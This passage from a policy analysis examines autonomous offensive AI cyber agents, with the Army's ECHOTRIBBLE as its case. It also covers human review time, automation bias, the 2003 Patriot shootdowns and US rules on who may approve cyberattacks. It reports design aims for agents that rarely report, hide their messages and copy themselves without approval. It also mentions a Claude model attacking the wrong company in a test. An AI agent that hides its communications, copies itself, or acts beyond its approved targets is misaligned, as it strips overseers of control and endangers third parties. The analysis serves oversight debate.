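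According to CFIC's event page, quoted in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tool has to run "with minimal human oversight", whether it is in a cloud system, on an air-gapped network or somewhere an adversary is actively resisting it. CFIC and the technology centre presented the idea in Augusta, Georgia, on 24 June 2026 to 43 people from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services and an Air Force cyber squadron. In one example from the slides, somebody loads the software onto a laptop. The software then finds a tablet, a Mac and a Windows computer nearby and builds a separate version of itself for each.

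Companies submitted 65 white papers. Five companies presented their ideas at a virtual event from 6 to 8 October, and the assessors chose one on the last day. CFIC said a statement of work and a contract would follow, but did not name the winner.

The slides give a prototype delivery date of around 23 November, about six months after a planned start in late May. But there was still no contract when the assessors chose the bid in October, so the November date looks too early unless the company already had most of the software. Six months from the choice of bid would be April 2027.

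Biddle (2026) reported further details from documents written for potential contractors in The Intercept article *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. A question-and-answer document describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. "Neutralizing" a target could mean disabling it permanently or temporarily, or deleting something from it. Neither the public pages nor these passages mention power grids or other machinery, so physical damage is a possible use but not a stated purpose. However, an agent that can reach air-gapped systems could be useful against industrial equipment, which often runs on isolated networks.

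Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's report, states that the Army could give the agents "predefined triggers" that determine what and where they attack. The agents would report back as little as possible, hide the messages they did send and in effect destroy themselves after completing the task.

The triggers are a form of target list, which a person could approve before launch. The other features reduce what a handler can do afterwards. If the agent rarely reports, the handler has few chances to refuse an action, and each time the agent copies itself onto another device, it makes a move that nobody approved. Self-destruction on completion is a weaker limit than an expiry date, because an agent that never finds its target never completes its task. The final design may well include a time limit. Army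 Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

The experts Biddle interviewed were worried. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called the idea "incredibly dangerous". Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, was worried specifically about the agent's route. He asked whether the agent would go through an American water utility, and take it down too, if an adversary were running its operations from the utility's computers. A target list might not prevent this, because the adversary's computer would legitimately be on it. Preventing it would take a separate rule about which machines the agent could pass through, or a person who approved each move.

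### How Army Cyber Command supervises its agents now

Army Cyber Command describes its own work in much more cautious terms. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference in Washington in October that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Staff watch agents do routine tasks, and a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may go on to do a task unsupervised. According to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, the board's oversight dates back to an earlier AI tool called QUESCRIBE, and the board is responsible for ethics, compliance and effective use.

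Eubank had made a similar point in August, saying in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026) that people were still responsible for all risk and that the command had "not turned any agents loose" to take risks themselves. The agents come from Task Force Lexington, a team of about eight to ten people that the command set up in April. By August, 17 groups of agents were searching the Pentagon's network every day, and agents had also taken on "red team" work, attacking their own side as a test.

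*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes how the command trains an agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, then lets it into the Army's network while people check its work and retrain it. The command removes restrictions step by step as the agent improves. Eubank said that none of the agents had "strayed" so far. That is mildly encouraging, but the agents were working on a network whose owners know what is on it and can switch things off. If an agent were operating in a foreign power grid, its handlers would have neither advantage.

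The phrase "human in the loop" also seems to cover more here than approval of each action. Ceder reports that every team of agents checked in with its human team daily. A daily check-in may suit an agent that searches logs for intruders, but under the same rule the agent in the substation case could finish the whole operation between two check-ins. Eubank's remarks neither describe nor rule out a stricter rule for attacks.

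Eubank's account and the ECHOTRIBBLE documents can both be accurate, because Eubank was describing the agents the command already has, while the documents set requirements for one it wants to buy. The governance board could insist on approval before each attack on a connected network, even if the tool could attack without it. Inside an air-gapped network, the agent would have no way to request approval, so the board could only decide beforehand whether to send it in and with what limits.

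The Army expects to supervise less over time. In April, Eubank told reporters that using AI was "not just about augmenting the human", and Axios reports that the Army and technology companies discussed which processes they could eventually automate completely. That exercise concerned defence, as does Project Griffin. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told DefenseScoop and others at an August conference that the project would give the Army agents that respond to intruders together with a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". Defensive agents mostly act on the Army's own computers, where mistakes are easier to find and reverse, so letting them work alone is a smaller step than releasing an offensive agent.

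### What the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive would require

The Pentagon already has rules for physical weapons that would address several of these problems. Its Directive 3000.09 requires that a weapon be shown to perform reliably under realistic conditions. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and comply with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement.

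The full text from the Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators what state it is in and how to switch its functions on and off. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them.

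The directive's original 2012 version, which had no major update until 2023 (Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*), also dealt with lost communications. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost contact, it was not to select and attack targets that an operator had not already selected. Under an equivalent rule, if the agent in the substation case lost its connection in the fifth hour, it could still open breakers its handler had already picked, but it could not choose others.

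The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) does not bind a cyber agent, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) also notes. The exclusion applies even though the directive's applicability section covers force that is "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic". An agent that chose a substation and opened its breakers would therefore be exempt from requirements that a drone would have to meet if it chose the same substation and bombed it. Other rules, including the law of war, still apply to the agent, but they do not specify how its designers should handle a failed connection.

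The update the White House ordered in June 2026 gave the Pentagon a chance to close this gap. Just Security said in July that the update should address "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for AI systems that plan and carry out actions in several steps. The existing definitions did not make clear where such systems belonged. Deleting the cyber exclusion would not be enough, and a cyber version would have to state the limits in terms of networks and machines, because phrases such as "geographic area" are hard to apply to an agent that can reach computers in several countries within a minute.

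### Limits set by the model's supplier

The company that supplies the AI model can also limit how it is used. It can train the model to refuse some requests, write restrictions into its contract, monitor how customers use the model, and cut off those who break the terms. Monitoring customers and cutting them off both require access to the system the model runs on. If a government runs the model on its own classified computers, the supplier may see very little and would have to rely mainly on the contract and the model's training.

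Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over such restrictions in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic refused to drop them, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

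The dispute showed that a supplier can refuse a government customer, and that the customer can retaliate and look for another supplier. It was less clear what a ban on fully autonomous weapons would mean for cyber operations. If a contract used the Pentagon's definitions and exclusions, the ban might not cover the agent in the substation case, even though it selected and attacked a target by itself. To prevent this, a supplier would have to name cyber operations in the contract or list actions that require a person's approval, such as sending commands to industrial equipment.

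Restrictions from the leading AI companies may not affect the Army's agents much, because a company cannot withdraw a model that the Army is not using. Eubank told DefenseScoop in August that Army Cyber Command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, although it still had support from industry. Eubank cited cost and a lack of AI governance, not suppliers' restrictions.

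## How much time is left for human judgement

A pause before the breakers open helps only if the handler has time to use it. The time available depends on the stage of the operation. Preparation can take months, moving through a network takes hours or sometimes minutes, and the physical effect may take seconds.

### Months, hours and seconds

Spies who get into a network tend to stay there. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins. Intruders in espionage cases went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all cases. Some who used malware called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. The true figures are probably higher, because the data leave out intruders nobody has found. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid and the one on the Saudi plant also fit this pattern,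 since both took months to prepare.

Criminals move much faster. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that monitors its customers' computers, measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 minutes the year before, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike also reports an intrusion in which data began leaving the network within four minutes of first access. Its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

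Mandiant reports that when one criminal group breaks in and hands its access to another, the median time between the two events fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the two groups have agreed on the handover beforehand rather than deciding on it within those 22 seconds.

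Both companies sell protection against fast attackers, and both count only the cases they see, which are mostly theft, extortion and spying. None of these figures measures an attack on machinery. The fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy range, at a little over five hours, is a better guide to how long it takes to get from a foothold to a well-defended target. It took far longer than a criminal's breakout because a breakout is only the first move beyond the foothold.

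The last stage takes hardly any time. In the substation case, the breakers open 40 seconds after the agent decides to open them. The Pentagon's 48-hour deadline for notifying Congress of certain cyber operations starts only after the breakers have opened.

### What a real review requires

Suppose the agent doesn't have to wait, and the handler can only step in to stop it. The handler can change the outcome only if:

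time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to send the order < time until the effect cannot be undone

The time for judgement starts when the handler can first see what the agent is about to do. The times below are invented and apply only if the handler is already at the screen.

| Step | Watching the agent open the breakers | Reviewing the plan beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Notice what the agent intends | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
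| Understand what it will do | 45 seconds | 60 minutes |
| Decide | 10 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Send the order | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Total | 65 seconds | 90 minutes |
| Time available | 40 seconds | Up to 6 hours |

Understanding the action accounts for most of the time in both columns. A handler can read "opening breakers 4 and 7" in a second or two, but finding out whether breaker 7 feeds a hospital means looking at a grid diagram or asking an engineer. Sending the order can also take longer than the time listed in the table. An agent that is trying to stay hidden may check for messages only every ten minutes, so a stop order could arrive long after the power has gone out.

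The handler can't use all six hours either. The handler can study the base and its surroundings from the start, but the exact commands don't exist until the agent has reached the control system or at least learned how it works. If that happens in the last half hour, a 90-minute review doesn't fit unless the agent waits.

If the agent must get approval before it opens the breakers, its speed no longer limits the time for review. The handler can take 90 minutes or a day, and the remaining limit is the risk that somebody discovers the agent in the meantime.

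There is also some doubt about where the 40 seconds should end. An open breaker can be closed again, so the deadline for preventing a death may come after the blackout has started. It could be hours later if the hospital's generator starts, but a patient on a ventilator may have only minutes if the generator fails. The handler doesn't know which will happen and has to plan for the shorter time. Once the power is out, a stop order is also not enough, because somebody has to restore the power.

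Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The group concludes that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that they gain little after about seven. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars.

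That may be true of a driver looking at a road, where most of what matters is in view, but a handler could study a network diagram for an hour without learning that the hospital's generator is broken. The group describes five seconds as the lower end of what is possible, and says operators would also need training and a display that shows why the machine recommends an attack. A rule for cyber operations would do better to list what the handler must know before approving an attack, and base the time allowed on how long it takes to learn it.

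### The load on reviewers

There may be enough time to review one action but not all of them. Suppose an agent takes 600 consequential actions an hour, meaning actions that could harm somebody or expose the operation, and a person needs 60 seconds to review each one. Each hour of operation then requires 600 minutes of review, or ten people working without pause. If each person can concentrate for only 45 minutes an hour, the operation needs 14 reviewers. This is enough only if requests arrive evenly. If they come in bursts, either the agent has to wait or the reviewers have to hurry.

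Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 actions include 10 harmful ones and that reviewers catch 80 percent of those, so two get through. A second team with the same catch rate would reduce the expected number to 0.4 (10 × 0.2 × 0.2), but only if its mistakes are independent of the first team's. Two teams that read the same misleading summary from the agent will probably miss the same harmful actions.

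False alarms make this worse. If the reviewers wrongly stop 1 percent of the 9,990 harmless actions, they refuse about 100 harmless actions along with the eight harmful ones, so more than nine in ten of their refusals are mistakes. Reviewers who find that their refusals are nearly always mistakes will tend to refuse less, and more harmful actions will get through.

These numbers are invented, but some real workloads are far larger. CrowdStrike reports that its threat hunters' systems produce more than 14 million leads a day, and that AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads as people do. At 60 seconds each, reading them all would take more than 29,000 people working eight-hour days. CrowdStrike calls manual review at that scale "unfeasible" and uses AI to sort the leads first. Its customers receive about 36,000 notifications and alerts a year, or roughly 100 a day. Sorting makes the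 work possible, but software then determines what people see, and an error is hard to catch when nobody checks what the software discarded.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air defence missile system had to pick out very rare threats. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board, which counted nine ballistic missile attacks that the Patriot batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft flights, nearly all of them friendly, in the first 30 days of combat. The crews shot down two of those aircraft, killing three people.

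The first was a British Tornado jet, on 22 March 2003. According to Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, the battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and fired in self-defence. The aircraft's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. The British inquiry also blamed the Patriot computer's loose criteria for identifying such missiles, according to a summary published by the UK Ministry of Defence. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that American investigators found the crew had followed its procedures and had not been negligent.

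The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the inquiry. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives less than ten seconds, but the inquiry is the better source. A minute might have been enough, because the inquiry concluded that if the crew had held its fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system rather than take a second look.

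*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how commanders then tried to add a human check. Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of the shootdowns. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Commanders left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made them ready.

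Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target, detected a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it.

The new check stopped either everything or nothing, so when the officer lifted it, the machine went ahead with a decision that no person had reviewed. An agent held at the substation could fail in the same way if the handler's only control is a general pause. A handler who releases the pause to let the agent look at one more computer might also release the commands to the breakers. It's safer if the handler has to approve those particular commands.

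An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thinks was unfair. He had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army was trusting automation too much. He believes people are very poor at the job the Army had assigned, which was to watch a machine that is nearly always right and step in when it isn't. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army later taught crews to question the system's identifications, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

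### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice more readily than it deserves. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether a military aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at each aircraft. Some identifying features were partly hidden, and in the harder rounds one was hidden completely. In most rounds, after giving an answer, participants got a recommendation described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

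People changed their answers after 23 percent of the recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little more, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as beginners' overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much and more knowledge corrects it.

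The curve shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them, because some of them switched from a wrong answer to a right one. The participants were also barely better than chance at the task, getting 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, and people who are guessing have little reason to ignore advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Across all trials in the easier rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9 percent. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences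 such as practice scores, the rates were about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

So the cadets were misled less than half as often, though about one wrong recommendation in twelve still changed their answer. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military and AI training helped, but they can't show this with their study design. The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent).

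The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, there should be about 524 trials, and the researchers count 516. Their total therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, so keeping that answer wasn't a rejection of advice. Real distrust can still be deadly, as when the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, in Kahn and colleagues' account, rejecting the computer's correct identification of it.

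Both experiments tested whether people act on bad advice. Neither put anyone in charge of an AI agent or tested whether people fail to act when the machine raises no alarm, which is the more likely failure for a handler on the loop. The closest evidence comes from the incidents of 2026, in which Anthropic's models ran for 10 to 34 hours at a time without anyone intervening, and AISI's staff took three days to notice what their agents were doing. Neither case tested alert supervisors, but in both, noticing alone took far longer than the agent in the substation case needs for its whole operation.

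### Whether review at machine speed is a fiction

Some writers conclude that human review of fast AI systems is mostly for show. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that if a reviewer has to redo the AI's work to check it, there is little point in using the AI, but a reviewer who doesn't redo it adds little. Under pressure, review becomes rubber-stamping, which slows the operation without making it safer.

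The piece has a good example from outside AI of human oversight making little difference. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and, to satisfy Pentagon rules, hired Americans to enter the changes for them. An American was always in the loop, but these "digital escorts" often didn't understand what they were entering.

Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, go further and call meaningful human control in machine-speed conflict "largely an illusion", although they say fully autonomous war between AI systems is not yet possible. They rely partly on reports that Israeli officers spent as little as 20 seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen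 to accept.

The usual reply is that a person doesn't have to review everything. Paul Scharre, quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a weapon can often keep a human in the loop without much delay, because the person only has to authorise the target, not steer the weapon. The Cipher Brief piece similarly proposes different rules for reversible and irreversible actions, and says an organisation can make review genuine by slowing the system down or narrowing what it does.

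In the substation case, the reply is convincing for the breakers. Of the 3,600 actions in the illustration, perhaps a dozen would cross into another organisation's network or send a command to industrial equipment. One person could review those in two hours, at ten minutes each, and the agent could do everything else at its own speed.

But this works only if somebody can tell in advance which dozen actions matter. Commands to a breaker use special protocols, so ordinary code can recognise them and hold them back. Other harmful actions look routine. When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company in Anthropic's test, it took the same actions it would have taken against the right one. If the agent decides what to send for review, it will leave out the mistakes it doesn't recognise. The fiction argument is therefore much stronger for movement through a network than for the final command, and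 a government that reviews only the final command has to accept some risk to the owners of the machines along the way.

### Defending against an attack and launching one

Most of the case for machine speed comes from defence. If an intruder can move to a second computer in 27 seconds, a defender who needs ten minutes to approve cutting off the first one may be too late. According to an industry tracker cited by The Cipher Brief, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. For flaws with a published, working demonstration of an attack, 88 percent of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours.

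Missile defence has the same problem. Despite the criticism of how the Army used the Patriot, Hawley still thinks defending against a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation, because people approving each shot could not keep up. After a Patriot shot down an F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so Hawley thinks the rule effectively put the Patriot out of action, though luckily no more missiles came.

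Mistakes in cyber defence usually do less harm than a wrongly fired missile, since defenders can reconnect their own computers. But cutting off a machine that controls a turbine or a hospital ward can cause harm that reconnecting it may not undo, so even defenders need some exceptions.

A planned attack is rarely this urgent, because the attacker chooses the moment. If the handler needs another day to find out about the hospital, the base will normally still be there. Mandiant's espionage cases suggest that a careful intruder can often wait for months. Figures on how fast criminals move, or how quickly companies must fix their software, are therefore very weak evidence of whether a government has time to approve a blackout.

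Attackers do face some deadlines. The adversary may discover the agent or fix the flaw the agent used to get in, but that usually takes days or weeks. A blackout may have to coincide with a raid, as the one in Caracas apparently did, but planners know the time of the raid beforehand and can have the commands reviewed and approved before it starts. An attacker is as short of time as a defender only when a target appears without warning and may soon vanish, which isn't true of a substation.

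The hardest case is a counterattack during an attack. Suppose an adversary's AI agent is opening breakers in the defender's power grid, and the quickest way to stop it is to disable the foreign computer that controls it. That computer belongs to a third party and might also run a clinic or a water plant, but the defender can't find out in the few seconds available. To strike back that fast, a government has to approve the strike in advance, without knowing which computer it will hit.

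## Who in the US executive may approve an attack

A planned attack usually leaves time to ask for approval, but the US rules on whom to ask are mostly secret. The public record consists mainly of a leaked 2012 directive, officials' descriptions of its 2018 replacement, and a memorandum on private companies that the White House published in August 2026. How high a request must go depends largely on how much harm the attack is expected to do, so whoever makes that forecast has a lot of influence over who decides.

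### From the handler to the president

By law, operational orders go from the president to the Secretary of Defense and then to the head of a combatant command, which for most cyberattacks is Cyber Command. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives advice and passes on orders but does not command forces. The handler is at the bottom of the chain, below the officers who lead Cyber Command's teams. Requests for approval go up the same chain.

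The secretary also has civilian advisers outside this chain. One is the assistant secretary for cyber policy, Sutton (2026), who told a House committee in April that the job includes overseeing the department's policy on cyber operations.

*A Smarter Approach to Cyber Attack Authorities* (Carvelli, 2018), written by an Army major, describes how the process had worked until then. A commander in the field who wanted a cyberattack asked the president or the secretary of defense. If the request was approved, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the authorisation to Strategic Command, which told Cyber Command to carry out the attack. The Strategic Command step was already out of date when the paper was published, because Cyber Command had become a separate combatant command in May 2018. Carvelli put the wait at hours to days, whereas the same commander could approve the bombing of a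 building in minutes.

The military's request forms aren't public. The best guide to their contents is the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, the 2012 directive better known as Presidential Policy Directive 20 or PPD-20, which lists what officials had to weigh. A request based on that list might look like this in the substation case:

| Part of the request | What it would cover | What could be wrong |
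|---|---|---|
| Target | The breakers, their owner and their location | The agent may have found a similar substation |
| Expected effect | How long the base will be without power | Engineers may close the breakers within minutes, or the base may have generators |
| Collateral damage | Who else is on the line, including the hospital | The network diagram may be out of date |
| Risk of retaliation | What the adversary might do in return, and to whom | The adversary may misread the attack |
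| Intelligence lost | What the United States learns through this access and would stop learning | Analysts may not know yet what the access is worth |

Intelligence loss matters more in a cyberattack than in a bombing. A blackout prompts the adversary to look for an intruder, and the search may uncover other American spying on the same network. The same officer has traditionally headed both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, and so has been responsible for the attack and the spying it might expose.

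Under PPD-20, officials also had to consider whether an operation would make the internet less stable or set a precedent that the United States would regret.

### PPD-20 and "significant consequences"

President Obama approved PPD-20 in October 2012. It was top secret, and the public learned its contents only because Edward Snowden leaked it the following year. It required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation "reasonably likely" to have "significant consequences", which it defined as any of these:

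- loss of life
- significant action against the United States in response
- significant damage to property
- serious harm to American foreign policy
- serious economic harm to the United States

The head of the department proposing the operation decided whether it met this test. If the Secretary of Defense judged serious consequences unlikely, he did not need the president's specific approval, although other departments might object when the Pentagon consulted them. The president's approval of a larger military action also covered the cyberattacks specified in it. There was a separate procedure for emergencies.

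The threshold applied to spying as well as attacks. An intelligence mission needed the president's approval if it was reasonably likely to trip a breaker by accident and kill somebody. That would matter for an AI agent, which in the substation case spends most of its time looking around inside equipment it could also disrupt.

Operations below the threshold still needed considerable review. Departments had to coordinate attacks with the State Department and the senior American intelligence officers in the countries concerned. They could take unsettled policy questions to a working group, and disputes could go from there to a committee of deputy secretaries and then to one of cabinet members. The government also generally had to get consent from any country where it expected effects, except for self-defence, military action the president had approved, and cases the president exempted individually.

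The directive also required "all reasonable efforts" to identify who owned the target and who else an attack might affect, so officials could not ignore the hospital merely because they had no information about it.

### NSPM-13 and what has changed since

President Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The text is still secret, and Congress waited more than a year to see it.

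The clearest public description came from Grynkewich, an officer on the military's Joint Staff. Breaking Defense's *Trump Eases Cyber Ops, But Safeguards Remain* (2018) quotes Grynkewich as saying that the president could now delegate certain powers to the secretary "for a particular mission" and within policy limits. The Pentagon's top lawyer later used similar terms, describing "well-defined authorities" for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

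Under these descriptions, the president first gives the secretary authority over a mission, such as disrupting one hostile hacking group, and the secretary can then approve operations within it. The secretary has no general permission to attack. Lawfare's *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* adds that whoever receives the authority can also decide coordination questions that would otherwise go to the National Security Council, where the president's senior advisers meet. The Pentagon could therefore gain some control over how much other departments' objections count.

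The secretary's authority seems to have an upper limit. Engadget's *White House authorizes military cyber operations* (2018), which relies on Washington Post reporting, describes the policy as covering actions below the "use of force" threshold. If government lawyers thought blacking out a base and a hospital crossed that threshold, the secretary would presumably have to go back to the president. The word "time-sensitive" might be a second obstacle, because the base will probably still be there next week, but officials could argue that the agent's access won't last.

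It's less clear how far down the secretary may delegate this authority. CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities* describes the policy as letting both the Pentagon and Cyber Command authorise operations without White House approval. This suggests that the commander can approve some operations, but the terms are not public. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, the secretary is to conduct cyber operations, including clandestine ones, "when appropriately authorized to do so", but that phrase does not specify who must authorise them.

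The Biden administration began to review NSPM-13 in 2022. One issue was whether and how the United States should warn a third country before an operation enters its networks. Lawfare reports that the State Department was expected to gain more say over this. An AI agent that chooses its own route would make such warnings harder to give, because its handler may learn that it is going through a server in a neutral country only when it arrives there, too late for a warning.

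The State Department apparently lost the argument. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* reported in November 2022, citing two unnamed sources, that the Defense Department had largely kept its powers. The exact changes remained secret.

The second Trump administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13, among other documents, after releasing its new national cyber strategy, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, which quotes a report by Nextgov. The strategy came out in March 2026. The administration does not seem to have announced a replacement for NSPM-13 since then, though it could have adopted one in secret, so outsiders can't be sure who may approve the substation attack today. A reasonable guess is the secretary if the president has already delegated the mission, and the president otherwise.

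### The August 2026 memorandum on private companies

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a memorandum that creates a different chain of approval, for attacks by private companies on foreign criminal groups. Its main text is public, unlike that of NSPM-13.

The programme belongs to the National Coordination Center, a federal body set up under a 2025 executive order. Two directors run it, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private Sector Participation* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the approval process. A vetted company collects information about a criminal group from businesses and government agencies, and uses it to propose an operation to the centre. The directors review the proposal,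 and the company may act only after receiving written approval and direction.

Companies therefore can't attack on their own initiative. The law firm Wiley says in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* that the memorandum does not authorise "hack back", in which the victim of an attack breaks into the attacker's computers without asking the government.

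The operations can still have physical effects, because the memorandum's definition of a "Cyber Effects Operation" mentions industrial control systems and includes disrupting or destroying physical infrastructure that computers control. A company could, for example, propose to cut the power to a building where a gang runs online frauds.

The directors may not approve every such proposal. They have no authority over operations that result in "Critical Outcomes", and an action falls into that category if it is likely to do either of two things:

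- cause loss of life or serious injury
- amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law

The differences from the 2012 test are considerable.

| | PPD-20 (2012) | August 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Loss of life | Loss of life or serious injury |
| Damage to property | Counts if significant | Counts only if it amounts to a use of force or armed attack |
| Retaliation, harm to foreign policy or the American economy | Counts if serious enough | Does not count by itself |
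| Likelihood | "Reasonably likely" | "Likely" |
| Who makes the forecast | Head of the department conducting the operation | The two directors, by implication |
| Who decides above the threshold | The president | The published text does not name anyone |

The last row is a serious gap. Such operations may have to go to the president, or there may be no way to approve them within the programme. The answer may also be in a classified annex, which governs the programme's workflow and the rules for checking that a target really is a criminal group.

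Leaving out retaliation matters most in Russia. *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how hard it is to draw the line between criminal hackers and the government there. The memorandum excludes a group only if it is an institutional part of a foreign government or is "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials must assume that it is neither unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. A gang that steals for itself but sometimes works for Russian intelligence would therefore remain a permitted target. The Russian government might well retaliate for an attack on such a gang, but that risk would not, by itself, take the decision away from the two directors.

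#### When an operation goes wrong

The memorandum orders the directors to write detailed procedures that include duties for the companies. If a company discovers it has exceeded what the directors approved, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop, limit the damage to the privacy of anyone affected and immediately notify the centre. The centre must then tell the Department of Justice.

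A company must also notify the centre immediately if it comes to believe, on reasonable grounds, that an approved operation "may result in Critical Outcomes". This threshold is lower than the one for approval, which depends on whether such an outcome is likely. A company that believes there is a modest chance of a death must therefore report it, even though the directors could have approved the operation knowing of that chance.

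But the published text requires a company to stop only when its operation exceeds its limits. Suppose a company has approval to cut the power to the fraud gang's building and then learns that the line also supplies a hospital. It is still doing what the directors approved, so the text clearly requires it to report but not to stop. Someone at the centre would probably tell the company to stop if the report arrived in time. Adding one sentence to the procedures could close this gap.

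There is also no rule for AI agents. Under the only related provision, the centre must use automation to "streamline" parts of the programme where appropriate, which could mean software that helps to sort proposals. The directors must approve every operation in writing, but one operation may include hundreds of actions, and the published text does not specify how many a company may leave to a machine. The duty to stop also depends on the company discovering its own mistake. If that took three days, as it did for AISI's staff, the company would report the damage too late to prevent it.

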